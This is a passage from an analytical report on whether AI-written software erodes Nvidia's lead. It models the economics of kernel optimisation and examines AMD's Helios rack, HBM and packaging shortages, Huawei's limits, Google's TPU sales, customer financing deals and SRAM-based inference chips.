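M × b × θ^b × s^(b−1) = 1

Solving this for s and inserting the result gives

performance = (b × θ × M)^(b/(1−b))

For two firms with markets M₁ and M₂, both b and θ cancel out of the ratio:

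performance ratio = (M₁/M₂)^(b/(1−b))

AI can therefore make software a million times cheaper without changing the leader's relative advantage.

In the ceiling case, performance is G × (1 − e^(−θs)), which approaches a limit, G, but never passes it. The firm now stops spending when M × G × θ × e^(−θs) = 1, so its distance from the limit is

G − performance = 1/(θM)

This gap shrinks towards zero for both firms as θ grows, and the leader's advantage goes with it.

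The table uses M₁ = 10 for the leader and M₂ = 1 for the rival, close to the 12-to-1 ratio between Nvidia's and AMD's data-centre revenue. It also assumes b = 0.2 and G = 1.

| θ | Power law: leader | Power law: rival | Ratio | Ceiling: leader | Ceiling: rival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.80 | 1.78 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.90 |
| 20 | 2.51 | 1.41 | 1.78 | 0.995 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 200 | 4.47 | 2.51 | 1.78 | 0.9995 | 0.995 | 1.005 |

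Performance depends only on θ × M, so in both cases a tenfold increase in AI productivity (θ) takes a rival with a tenth of the leader's market (M) exactly to the leader's previous performance. Under the power law, the leader's performance rises by the same proportion as the rival's, but under the ceiling the leader barely improves because it was already close to the maximum.

As θ rises from 2 to 200, the leader's spending rises from 2.8 to 8.9 in the power-law case but falls from 1.5 to 0.04 in the ceiling case. Besiroglu's prediction that total software costs will keep rising therefore depends on either something like the power law or a market that grows fast enough to offset the ceiling.

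The model leaves out the habits of large companies. In another note, Besiroglu reviews research on why established firms underinvest in disruptive technology. One reason is that a new product takes sales from the firm's old one. Xerox had invented the core technology of small copiers, but took almost eight years to respond to competitors who sold them, and lost half its market share. If fear of losing existing sales made Nvidia act as if its market were 5 instead of 10, its lead in the power-law case would fall from 78% to 50%. Shan and colleagues see a risk that Nvidia will be slow, since even simple tasks there need approval from several layers of management. But Nvidia rewrites kernels early for each new chip, which doesn't look like underinvestment.

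### Which case fits GPU software?

The result in the power-law case is very sensitive to b. A leader with a market ten times as large has an advantage of 1.3 times at b = 0.1, ten times at b = 0.5 and 10,000 times at b = 0.8. If b is 1 or more, extra effort is always worthwhile, so the model has no solution.

Besiroglu has helped to estimate a related quantity. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), which he wrote with Ege Erdil and Anson Ho, measures the returns to research: roughly, the percentage by which performance eventually improves for each 1% increase in research effort. For the chess program Stockfish, the field with the best data, the estimate is 0.825. The 90% ranges for other fields are wide:

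| Field | Returns to research, 90% range |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 0.25–3.10 |

None of these ranges suggests that software research has nearly stopped producing gains. But the figures don't transfer directly to kernels, because chess programmers can keep inventing better ways to search for a move, while the speed of a fixed calculation on a fixed chip is limited by the roofline. With b = 0.825, the model would give the leader a 50,000-fold advantage, but a kernel already at 40% of a chip's peak can become at most 2.5 times as fast with the same arithmetic.

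The ceiling case fits single kernels better, as the small gains from the latest attention kernels also suggest. Cheap software should remove most of Nvidia's lead at this level, and it already seems to have done so for some models on single machines.

If the two firms' chips differ, their ceilings, G₁ and G₂, also differ. As θ grows, the firms' performance ratio approaches G₁/G₂, whatever the sizes of their markets. Dwarkesh Patel suggested the same outcome to Huang, saying that if large customers can write their own kernels, chip firms may have to compete on arithmetic and memory bandwidth per dollar.

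No one has calculated a comparable limit for whole systems. Huang says Nvidia got 30 to 50 times more from Blackwell than from Hopper by changing the processors, network, libraries and algorithms together, and argues that programmers could not have done this without CUDA. His figure includes gains from better hardware, so it does not isolate the contribution of software. But it suggests that a firm can keep raising the maximum performance of a whole system after its individual kernels are nearly perfect.

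### A target that keeps moving

New chips and models also give rivals a new chance to get ahead. AMD says it took the lead on MiniMax M3 within days of the model's 2026 release, after its ATOM engine gained FP4 support, and that Nvidia then quickly caught up. This is AMD's own account, and some of the early lead may have come from using FP4, a shorter number format. Still, AMD moved much faster than it had with DeepSeek R1.

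New AI models preserve a firm's software lead only if they come out quickly relative to the time rivals need to optimise for them. Suppose a new model comes out every 90 days, and each firm's software approaches the maximum speed for that model exponentially. Nvidia reaches 95% of the maximum in 6 days and a rival in 60. Averaged over the 90 days, Nvidia runs at 98% of the maximum and the rival at 78%, so Nvidia is about 25% faster. If AI makes both firms optimise ten times as quickly, the rival also averages 98% and Nvidia's lead falls to 2%. But if AI also leads to new models every 9 days, Nvidia's lead returns to about 25%.

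Chips are unlikely to change ten times as often, because factories need time to make them, and Huang promises one new generation a year. Models and serving methods can change faster. Shan and colleagues report that the total number of experts in recent models has grown from 128 to as many as 512, while each token still uses only 4 to 10. Such models depend more on moving data between chips, so fast kernels on one machine matter less.

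Shan and colleagues report that Nvidia is already working on dividing the job further. In decode, the attention layers have to read each user's KV cache but the expert layers don't, so an operator can run the two on different kinds of chip. At its 2026 conference, Nvidia announced a chip called Groq 3 LPX that runs the expert layers alongside its GPUs. AMD has to match both the new software and the new hardware.

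### Agents need GPUs too

Even very cheap code has to run on its target chip before anyone can trust it. According to Shan and colleagues, an AMD engineer working on inference across several machines used to need a couple of servers. Now one engineer can run dozens of agents, which can start dozens more, and each needs GPUs for its tests. AMD's shortage of internal GPUs therefore limits how much it can gain from agents.

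In the model, such a shortage can preserve a lead even under a ceiling. Suppose test machines limit the rival's effective effort to 1 and Nvidia's to 10. With G = 1, the rival can reach only 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%, of the ceiling, while Nvidia can reach more than 99.99%. Better agents raise these figures only if they also need fewer tests.

New chips make the shortage worse. AMD has to test its software on both the MI355X and the MI455X, because they need different kernels. In July 2026 the public SGLang project built its software for the MI455X every night but didn't test the builds, because it had no MI455X to run them on. AMD had planned automated tests of vLLM and SGLang on the new chip for that month, but the date slipped to October, though its engineers hoped to finish earlier. Engineers can use a simulator until they have enough chips, but vLLM's early results from a simulator and the first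 MI455Xs varied a lot.

In an interview titled *Tuning GPU Performance with AI Agents* (Bronsdon, 2026), AMD's software chief, Anush Elangovan, says the company's capacity for automated tests has grown roughly tenfold across several generations of chips. He also says AMD's agents optimised 14,000 models in one pass when enough computing power was available. The need for enough computing power is consistent with Shan and colleagues' complaint. AMD could also still be far behind Nvidia after a tenfold increase in test capacity.

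AMD can fix the shortage by keeping more of its own GPUs, but that leaves fewer to sell. Customers can also help, as Anthropic did when it used Claude for its port, which required no agents or test cluster from AMD. As more large buyers install AMD's chips, more testing can happen on their machines.

### Does open code help agents?

Shan and colleagues think AMD is better placed to benefit from AI agents in one respect, because its compiler and most of its kernels are open source. If a model runs slowly on an AMD GPU, a customer's agent can trace the problem from PyTorch through the library and the compiler, fix the faulty code and send AMD the correction. Nvidia also publishes the source code for much of its software, but distributes cuBLAS and the last stage of its compiler only as compiled binaries. An agent can measure a slow cuBLAS kernel and write a replacement, but cannot read the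 original source code.

Nvidia has a different advantage, since language models were trained on far more public code for CUDA. AMD writes some of its newest kernels in FlyDSL, the language in which models did poorly in Alibaba's test. Reference kernels and advice improved the results in that test, so AMD's published code should help agents that have access to it. Proposed changes still need review. AMD's libraries received well over a hundred for the MI455X between spring and July 2026, and about a quarter were closed without being merged.

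AMD can also learn from open code written for Nvidia's chips, such as FlashAttention and much of vLLM, especially now that the MI455X works more like Nvidia's GPUs.

Copying weakens Besiroglu's argument even if software can keep improving without limit. In the model, each firm pays for all its own effort. With b = 0.2, the leader buys about 18 times as much effort as the rival and is 78% faster. If public code lets the rival reuse half of the leader's effective effort, the leader can be at most 2^0.2 times as fast, a lead of about 15%. Nvidia keeps more of its lead if its best work stays private or depends on features that the rival's chip lacks.

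## What protects a chip firm once its software can be matched?

A rival with software as good as Nvidia's would still need a rack of accelerators that works as one machine, and enough wafers, packaging and memory from suppliers to build it in quantity. AMD's newest chip beats Nvidia's on several specifications, but in 2026 AMD was struggling to get its first full rack into production.

### Why sparse models need a scale-up network

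A scale-up network links the accelerators in a rack at several times the speed of the network between racks. In AMD's Helios, each GPU can send 1,800 gigabytes a second to the other 71 in its rack, but only 200 gigabytes a second out of the rack in the configuration that Shan and colleagues expect most buyers to choose.

Sparse models put heavy traffic on these links because, in every layer, each token is sent to experts on several GPUs. In a hypothetical model with 60 such layers, each token is a list of 8,000 numbers. Sending the list to eight experts at one byte per number takes 64 kilobytes, and returning eight results at two bytes per number takes 128 kilobytes. Over 60 layers, the total is 11.5 megabytes per token. If each GPU contributes 64 tokens to a step, it sends about 740 megabytes, which takes 0.4 milliseconds inside the rack and 3.7 milliseconds over the slower network. A service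 that gives each user 100 tokens a second has 10 milliseconds per step, so the slower network would take more than a third of that time.

Inference engines can overlap some of the data transfer between GPUs with computation, but the rest delays every user. A small dense model can keep all its traffic inside one eight-GPU server, so fast links across a whole rack matter more as models get larger and sparser.

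A network with more chips is not always better. Huawei sells a system that links 384 chips and plans one with 8,192, while Nvidia's rack links 72. But all 72 GPUs in Nvidia's rack can transmit at full speed at the same time, whichever GPU they are sending to. In Huawei's larger system, data for a distant chip has to cross several layers of shared switches. Epoch AI points out that Huawei's figure of 1 terabyte a second per chip is only the rate at which a chip can put data into the network. Huawei does not publish the speed between distant chips. The system's software has to keep most traffic between nearby chips, which makes good software more important.

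### Vera Rubin and Helios

Nvidia's newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, contains 72 Rubin GPUs, and AMD's Helios rack contains 72 MI455X GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator* describes Helios as AMD's first system that can truly compete with Nvidia's racks. The table gives figures per GPU. Most are the makers' own peak figures as Shan and colleagues report them, but Rubin's link speed comes from Epoch AI.

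| | Nvidia Rubin | AMD MI455X |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC process for the compute dies | 3 nm | 2 nm |
| Peak rate in FP8 | 17,500 TFLOP/s | 20,000 TFLOP/s |
| HBM4 capacity | 288 GB | 432 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 22 TB/s | 23.3 TB/s |
| Fast links to other GPUs | 1.8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s |
| Switches in the rack | Nvidia's own | Broadcom's |

With perfect kernels, the MI455X would be 14% faster on compute-bound work and 6% faster on memory-bound work. Its memory capacity is a bigger advantage. A Helios rack holds 31 terabytes of HBM, compared with 21 in a Vera Rubin rack. The extra space could hold KV caches for about 2,000 more coding-agent sessions of 140,000 tokens, if the model's cache is as compact as DeepSeek R1's.

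Meta, one of AMD's largest customers, will get little of this benefit. Most of its orders are for a smaller version of the chip, with half the compute dies and half the memory stacks, each of them shorter. Scaling by the number and height of the stacks gives about 144 GB of memory, half of Rubin's capacity. Meta's recommendation teams chose this design for their own models. Shan and colleagues think AMD will lose orders as a result, because Meta's language-model researchers will prefer Rubin.

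AMD's lead in memory bandwidth would have been much larger if Nvidia had not changed its plans. AMD's MI455X has 12 stacks of HBM4 and Nvidia's Rubin has eight, so with equally fast memory AMD would have 50% more bandwidth. But in 2025 Nvidia asked for memory that runs at 10.7 gigabits a second per connection, well above the industry standard, while AMD's runs at 7.6. The memory makers had to rework their products and Rubin's production slipped, but they had solved the problem by July 2026. Suppliers have good reason to go to such trouble for the world's largest buyer of HBM.

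### AMD's first full rack

AMD matches the speed of Nvidia's links but needs more parts. Nvidia designed its switch chip for a rack of 72, so the capacity divides evenly at 400 gigabits a second per GPU. Broadcom's Tomahawk 6, the only switch this fast that AMD can buy, has 512 lanes and AMD's Helios rack uses 432, so about a sixth of the capacity AMD pays for is unused. AMD's schedule also depends on Broadcom's.

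The circuits that send data out of AMD's chip are weaker than Nvidia's, and the signal fades in the copper wires. Up to 85% of the links therefore need a retimer, a chip that receives a faint signal and sends on a clean copy. A rack needs more than 550 retimers, which also come from Broadcom. They add to the rack's cost and power use, and technicians have to tune them during setup. The copper connections at the back of Nvidia's rack need no retimers.

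AMD also copied a feature that Nvidia has since abandoned. In the first Blackwell racks, Nvidia ran cables over the circuit boards to connect the parts inside each tray. The cables were hard to assemble, so Nvidia designed Vera Rubin without them. By the time Nvidia announced the change, AMD could no longer redesign Helios.

In July 2026, Shan and colleagues reported that AMD's Helios was entering production slowly and that its rear connections were unreliable. Their report relies partly on supply-chain contacts, so outsiders cannot check these claims as they can check AMD's public code. Nvidia's progress is easier to confirm. Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale, according to Shilov, more than twice AMD's entire data-centre revenue in its latest quarter.

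Coding agents cannot repair a cable or strengthen a weak signal, so this lead would survive even if AMD's software became as good as Nvidia's. It may last only a generation or two, since AMD can learn from Helios as Nvidia learned from its mistakes with Blackwell. But Shan and colleagues expect AMD's next generation to join 256 GPUs across three racks, which will bring new manufacturing problems. Larger systems are causing problems for Nvidia too, and Epoch AI cites reports that Nvidia's denser racks for Rubin Ultra, Rubin's successor, have slipped to 2028.

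### Wafers, packaging and memory

TSMC makes the compute dies for both chips. AMD uses TSMC's newer 2-nanometre process and Nvidia uses its 3-nanometre process, so the two firms do not compete for wafers for these dies. They do compete for TSMC's packaging, for the same kind of memory, and for 3-nanometre wafers, which AMD uses for the MI455X's input and output dies.

Packaging became scarce because chip designers can no longer get enough performance from one die. Manufacturers cannot print a die larger than about 850 square millimetres. TSMC's CoWoS method puts several dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) side by side on a base with thousands of fine wires, which carry far more data than a circuit board could. In 2026 a package can be 5.5 times the size of the largest single die, and TSMC plans 9.5 times for 2027 and 14 times for 2028. Larger packages allow more powerful chips, but a failure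 in packaging wastes more good silicon and memory.

HBM makers stack memory dies on top of one another, a difficult process that few companies have mastered. In its model of chip production, Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia uses 52% of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44% in 2027 and 2028. These shares are not disclosed orders, but if they are about right, other buyers will find HBM easier to get. For example, if world output grew by 40% in 2027, a figure chosen only for illustration, Nvidia's supply would rise by 18% and all other buyers' combined supply by 63%.

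AMD's use of more HBM per chip is also a handicap while HBM is in short supply. With the memory for two MI455Xs, Nvidia can build three Rubins, which together have 31% more peak arithmetic throughput and 42% more bandwidth than the two AMD chips. However, Rubin needs a faster grade of memory, and not every stack produced will qualify.

The memory shortage has already changed products at both companies. AMD planned to add up to a terabyte of slower memory to each MI455X but dropped the plan, and Shan and colleagues believe tight supply was probably the reason. Nvidia is the largest buyer of memory, but Epoch AI reports that it is reducing the memory specifications of its flagship GPU for 2027 because memory is expensive and scarce.

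### Orders years ahead

Nvidia responded to the shortage by ordering much further ahead. According to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*, its supply commitments rose from $119 billion to $279 billion between April and July 2026, mainly because of memory. By October they had reached $390 billion.

| Due in | Supply and capacity commitments, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Rest of fiscal 2027 | $92 billion |
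| Fiscal 2028 | $87 billion |
| Fiscal 2029 | $88 billion |
| Later | $12 billion |

Suppliers hesitate to build a factory for demand that may disappear, and a firm order removes much of that risk. In November 2026, for example, Nvidia announced an agreement under which Kinsus, a Taiwanese substrate maker, will expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia by more than 3.5 times. Production should begin in the second half of 2027, and the full addition is due in the third quarter of 2028. A rival with enough money could sign a similar contract, but would probably also have to wait a year or two for the parts.

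Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* argues that Nvidia buys so much capacity at TSMC and other contractors that rivals effectively can't get enough. The evidence is stronger for memory, which accounts for most of the summer's increase, than for TSMC's wafers, because AMD got onto the 2-nanometre process first. The article also reports that Jensen Huang, who has since left as chief executive, had apparently begun to doubt whether the strategy could last.

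The headline's $530 billion matches the sum of the obligations in Nvidia's July accounts, including orders, leases and investments, plus its guarantees up to August. Guarantees make up only $108.5 billion of that, nearly all of it for a single campus in Ohio. Nvidia promised up to $105 billion to support building 4.25 gigawatts of data centres there. OpenAI will lease them for 20 years, and with limited exceptions they will contain only Nvidia's hardware. Nvidia estimates that each generation of chips for the site could bring in $150–200 billion.

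This kind of deal protects Nvidia's sales independently of its chip design. AMD cannot easily sell into a building reserved for Nvidia's chips, however good AMD's software gets. In return, Nvidia takes on part of the risk that OpenAI cannot pay its rent.

### Huawei has customers but too few chips

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, for example, has plenty of demand but cannot get enough chips made. It faces little foreign competition at home. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia's shipments of its older Hopper data-centre chips to China made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT accelerators for one site. That is half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

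US export controls keep Huawei from buying foreign HBM and from using TSMC's best processes. Its main Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, fits only about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC. SMIC's process also produces more defects, and a large die is more likely to contain one. If defects are spread evenly at a density D, the share of dies of area A without a defect is about e^(−DA). Huawei cut the size of its compute dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, probably for this reason. At a hypothetical density of 0.2 defects per square centimetre, this cut would raise the share of good dies from 26% to 45%.

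Memory limits Huawei even more. Epoch AI estimates that the company will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, half of them without any HBM.

| Chip | Estimated number in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled HBM |

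Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, which depends less on memory bandwidth, and saves its HBM for the 950DT. Epoch AI converts each firm's production into the number of H100s with the same peak rate. By this measure, Huawei will produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia 23 million. Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or at most 6% at the extremes of the estimates.

The stockpile of foreign memory will probably run out in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply that year, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Chinese memory makers are expanding quickly, so Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM should fall from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. But its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from 2.7 times to 9 times over the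 same period.

Satellite images provide separate evidence on the shortage. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, examined a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They counted and measured the rooftop cooling units to estimate how much heat the buildings can remove, and so how much power the computers inside can use. They then used Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were probably there. Four buildings have room for 286 megawatts of computing equipment, and three of them appear to be running.

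Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Even the top of the range would be about an eighth of it. Horinger is probably among the largest AI sites in China, and the country has plenty of electricity for more.

Huawei's software is also far behind CUDA. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site. The production estimates don't reflect this gap, because they are based only on the number of chips and their peak rates. If agents gave Huawei perfect software, it would get more work out of each chip, but at current production its output would still be less than a twentieth of Nvidia's.

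Limited access to manufacturing constrains Huawei severely and AMD much less. AMD can buy from the same suppliers as Nvidia if it outbids other customers, whereas Huawei has to get around government restrictions.

### Who gets the profit from scarcity?

A shortage raises the profit of whoever controls the scarce part, and Nvidia makes neither wafers nor memory. So far, though, Nvidia has kept most of the money. At its latest gross margin, it keeps about $75 of every $100 in revenue, and TSMC, the memory makers and its other suppliers must earn their profits from the remaining $25.

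Suppose memory accounts for $10 of that $25 (the $10 is an invented figure) and the memory makers double their prices. If Nvidia keeps its own price at $100, its margin falls from 75% to 65%, and the memory makers gain the $10 that Nvidia loses. If Nvidia raises its price to $110, its customers pay the extra $10 and Nvidia still earns $75. Its margin still falls, to 68%, so a lower margin doesn't necessarily mean Nvidia is earning less per chip.

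Some of this may already be happening. Nvidia expects its margin to fall next quarter, and Shilov reports that rising costs have led the company to revise its pricing strategy for fiscal 2028. The fall could be smaller than forecast, since the latest margin was 0.8 percentage points above Nvidia's prediction.

How long Nvidia can keep its share depends partly on its memory contracts. If its orders fix the price of memory for several years, Nvidia benefits from any price rise during that time. If the price follows the market, the orders guarantee supply, but the memory makers keep the extra profit. The totals Nvidia publishes do not show which pricing terms apply.

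Once supply catches up with demand, reserved capacity stops being an advantage and can become a burden. The goods Nvidia sold in the latest quarter cost about $29 billion to produce, and at that rate its $390 billion of commitments would cover more than three years of sales. If memory became plentiful in 2028, AMD could buy it at the lower market price, while Nvidia might still have to take deliveries at shortage prices.

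## What would threaten a position built on hardware?

Better racks and reserved memory protect Nvidia against firms that sell a similar product, but they offer less protection against customers that design their own chips or governments that forbid sales.

### Buyers that design their own chips

Google has used its own TPUs since 2015. Amazon designs an accelerator called Trainium, and Meta has one called MTIA, which it first developed for recommendation models. All three still rely on outside firms for manufacturing. Epoch AI says that Google designs the TPU's overall architecture, while Broadcom does the physical design and orders the chips from TSMC.

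Voronoi's *Ranked* compares shipments in the last quarter of 2025, counted in H100-equivalents.

| Designer | H100-equivalents shipped | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

These are estimates of peak arithmetic, so they ignore memory, networks and software. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database, which uses the same unit, gives a range for each chip whose top is typically about twice the bottom, and describes its Trainium figures as the least certain. Such counts omit Meta's MTIA and Microsoft's own chip, but Epoch AI notes that both companies make far fewer chips than Google or Amazon.

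Google's lead over the other in-house designers is even clearer in the total computing power each company owns. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total and more than any other company. TPUs account for almost 4 million of these. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle still got most of their computing power from Nvidia chips.

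### When an in-house chip pays

Nvidia's high margin is the main reason to design a replacement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a GPU costs $25 to make and sells for $100, and its share of the building and electricity costs another $50. A buyer designs a chip that also costs $25 to make and has a partner produce it at a 50% margin. The buyer pays $50 for the chip and $50 for the building and electricity, for a total of $100 instead of $150. The in-house chip breaks even if it does two-thirds of the GPU's work.

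If the chip does 80% of a GPU's work, matching one GPU costs $125, a saving of $25. A design and software team costing $2 billion a year would pay for itself once its chips replaced $8 billion of GPUs a year. Few companies buy that many GPUs. Google's parent, Alphabet, expects capital spending of $195–205 billion in 2026, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

Such a buyer can also afford to write its own software. Nvidia has to support every model its customers might run, but a laboratory with a handful of models needs fast kernels only for those, and can spread the cost over hundreds of thousands of chips. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Dylan Patel says the big laboratories forked the common open-source tools long ago or built their own. His interviewer says about ten companies develop leading models.

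Most other users have no such team. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts mentions of accelerators in open AI papers and projects that 91% of those in 2026 will be of Nvidia's chips. The count doesn't measure how much computing each paper used, but it suggests that most researchers still learn and work on Nvidia's platform.

Rental prices give some idea of what an alternative chip must offer to compete with GPUs. Patel says Amazon rents Trainium to Anthropic and OpenAI for less than $10 billion a year per gigawatt, compared with $12–13 billion for GPUs before this year's shortage. That is a discount of at least 17–23%. The price also falls if the chips perform badly, and the customer can cancel if they perform badly enough, so Amazon carries much of the risk.

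Nvidia's best defence is that its chips can run almost anything. A company may keep an accelerator for five years, but Patel says researchers at the laboratories don't know what kind of model they will be training a year from now. A specialised chip could run a new form of attention poorly. Google seems to take this risk seriously, since it has three TPU design programmes with different architectures, and some of its projects outside Gemini mainly use GPUs. It also rents GPUs from xAI at about $11 an hour each, though the general shortage of computing power probably explains much of that price.

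### Google starts selling TPUs

For years companies could use TPUs only in Google's cloud. *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) reports that Google now sells them as hardware too, though it keeps most for itself. Morgan Stanley expects these direct sales to bring in $84 billion in 2027 and $108 billion in 2028, according to *TPU 사업, 경쟁사 2배"⋯구글클라우드, AI 칩 사업 키운다* (정, 2026). The 2027 figure is about a fifth of Nvidia's current annualised data-centre revenue. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, says TPUs offer 2.7 times the performance per dollar in training and 80% more in inference, but 정 does not name the chip Kurian compared them with.

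Anthropic is the largest known outside customer. In its share-sale filing, it lists $161.2 billion for five-year leases of TPU systems through Broadcom and $114.5 billion for services from Google Cloud. It also estimates that it could spend a further $125–150 billion on TPUs between 2028 and 2031. Parekh puts the total at roughly $400 billion, about half of all Anthropic's computing commitments. The confirmed commitment to TPUs is lower, because the filing doesn't divide the cloud contract by type of chip and the last item is only an estimate.

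In October 2026, Oracle also said it would offer TPUs in its cloud from 2027, and OpenAI reportedly plans to buy some. Meta already runs AI services on them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. Meta uses a new version of the SGLang engine that works directly with PyTorch. The earlier version needed JAX, Google's own framework, so developers now have much less to rewrite. Amazon is also making Trainium more widely available, according to クラウド Watch's *GoogleとAWSがカスタムAIチップの提供を拡大* (2026).

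Google has a conflict of interest that Nvidia doesn't have. Every TPU it sells is one it can't use for Gemini. Customers such as OpenAI and Anthropic compete with Gemini, so they may hesitate to depend on Google for most of their computing power.

### A few buyers hold most of the chips

The five largest American data-centre operators, or hyperscalers, are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that they owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and that they provided around half of Nvidia's revenue from its main AI chips between 2023 and 2025.

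Nvidia's sales are becoming less concentrated, according to its accounts. In the latest quarter, hyperscale customers accounted for $60.1 billion of its $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue, secwatch.observer reports. Revenue from smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses grew by 195% in a year to $47.5 billion. The growth rates imply that the hyperscale share fell from about 69% to 56% over the year.

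But many of the smaller clouds rent their chips to the same few laboratories. For example, OpenAI gets most of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and the smaller cloud CoreWeave, so a chip sale to any of the three may depend on OpenAI's plans. Parekh reports that Jensen Huang put OpenAI's commitment to Nvidia servers at roughly $600 billion through 2030. That is about $136 billion a year if spread evenly from August 2026, or nearly a third of Nvidia's current data-centre revenue.

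A buyer as large as OpenAI can bargain with Nvidia without switching suppliers. After OpenAI began renting TPUs in 2025, it made a new deal with Nvidia and said it had no plans to use TPUs. A year later, it planned to buy them. Nvidia's terms may have put OpenAI off TPUs only temporarily, or OpenAI may need every chip it can get.

### AMD's discounts in shares

AMD rewards OpenAI and Meta with warrants, which let them buy AMD shares for almost nothing. According to Shan and colleagues, they earn the full amount only if they buy enough hardware and AMD's share price passes a series of levels up to $600.

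Suppose a customer spends $80 billion on hardware and earns 100 million shares. At $200 a share, it gets back $20 billion, a discount of 25%. At $600, it gets back $60 billion, or 75%. Shan and colleagues' figure of 105% for the real agreements means that the customer would get back 5% more than it spent on the hardware.

AMD pays no cash for this discount. Its other shareholders bear the cost, because each of their shares becomes a smaller part of the company. The discount is biggest if AMD does well, and a large order from OpenAI can itself raise AMD's share price. Nvidia would find this hard to copy because it is worth so much more than AMD that one order would barely move its share price.

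The warrants give AMD two of the customers it most needs, whose engineers can find faults in its software at full scale. But these deals are weak evidence that its chips can win customers at an ordinary price. In its deal with Anthropic, AMD instead invests in its customer, as Nvidia often does.

### Nvidia's investments in its customers

Nvidia has invested tens of billions of dollars in OpenAI, in addition to its guarantees for the Ohio campus. If, for example, Nvidia invests $10 billion in a laboratory that spends it all on Nvidia's hardware, Nvidia gets its $10 billion back, reports it as revenue at the usual 75% margin, and owns part of the laboratory. The hardware costs Nvidia about $2.5 billion to make.

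If that stake is worth $10 billion, Nvidia has given nothing away. If it turns out to be worthless, Nvidia has in effect handed over the hardware for free, yet its gross margin for the quarter of the sale stays the same. An ordinary price cut would have lowered the margin at once. Nvidia's steady margin may therefore overstate how well it is maintaining its prices, though the accounts don't show by how much. While chips are scarce, the investment costs Nvidia more than $2.5 billion, because another customer would have paid cash for the same hardware.

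Nvidia also supports small cloud companies. Patel sees this as an attempt to spread power among many companies, so that Nvidia depends less on buyers that design their own chips. The rapid growth in Nvidia's sales outside the hyperscalers fits that view.

Investment has not tied OpenAI to a single chip supplier. It uses or plans to use Google's TPUs, AMD's racks, and chips from Amazon and the startup Cerebras. Its own chip, designed with Broadcom, is due to enter service by the end of 2026.

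### Chips built for fast answers

Decode is slow on a GPU because the chip has to read the weights from HBM for every token. Groq and Cerebras, two American startups, avoid this by keeping the weights in SRAM, the fast memory inside the processor. Groq's first chip could read its SRAM at 80 terabytes a second, ten times the B200's memory bandwidth. Groq's compiler works out the timing of every operation before the program starts, so data arrives exactly when the arithmetic units need it. Cerebras makes each chip out of a whole silicon wafer.

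SRAM takes up far more silicon per byte than HBM. Groq's first chip held only 230 megabytes, and Cerebras's current wafer holds 44 gigabytes. A model with a trillion weights of half a byte each needs 500 gigabytes, which would fit on three B200s, 12 Cerebras wafers or about 2,200 of those Groq chips. The KV cache also takes up memory. If a model's cache is as compact as DeepSeek R1's, a coding session of 140,000 tokens needs about 5 gigabytes, so an otherwise empty wafer could hold the caches for eight such sessions.

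Patel thinks the main risk for Cerebras is that the largest models may not fit on its hardware. People will pay extra for speed mostly when they use the best models, which tend to be the biggest, and he doubts that a model with more than 10 trillion weights and a long context would fit. There is demand for speed, however, and his own company uses the fast mode of its AI tools almost all the time, although it costs far more than the normal one.

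Nvidia absorbed much of Groq in December 2025 by licensing its technology and hiring its founder and other staff, reportedly for about $20 billion. The resulting chip, the Groq 3 LPX, runs the expert layers while GPUs run attention. Its SRAM therefore only has to hold weights, and the KV caches can stay in the GPUs' larger memory.

According to Shan and colleagues, AMD's agreement with Cerebras splits inference between prefill and decode. Most naturally, AMD's GPUs would read the prompt and Cerebras's chips would write the answer. That should give very fast answers, but it would put the KV caches on Cerebras's chips, which have the least room for them.

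SRAM chips need no HBM, an advantage that matters more in a shortage. They could take the most profitable part of inference from GPUs if models stopped growing. As long as the best models keep getting bigger, SRAM chips are more likely to work alongside GPUs than to replace them.

### Models designed around a chip

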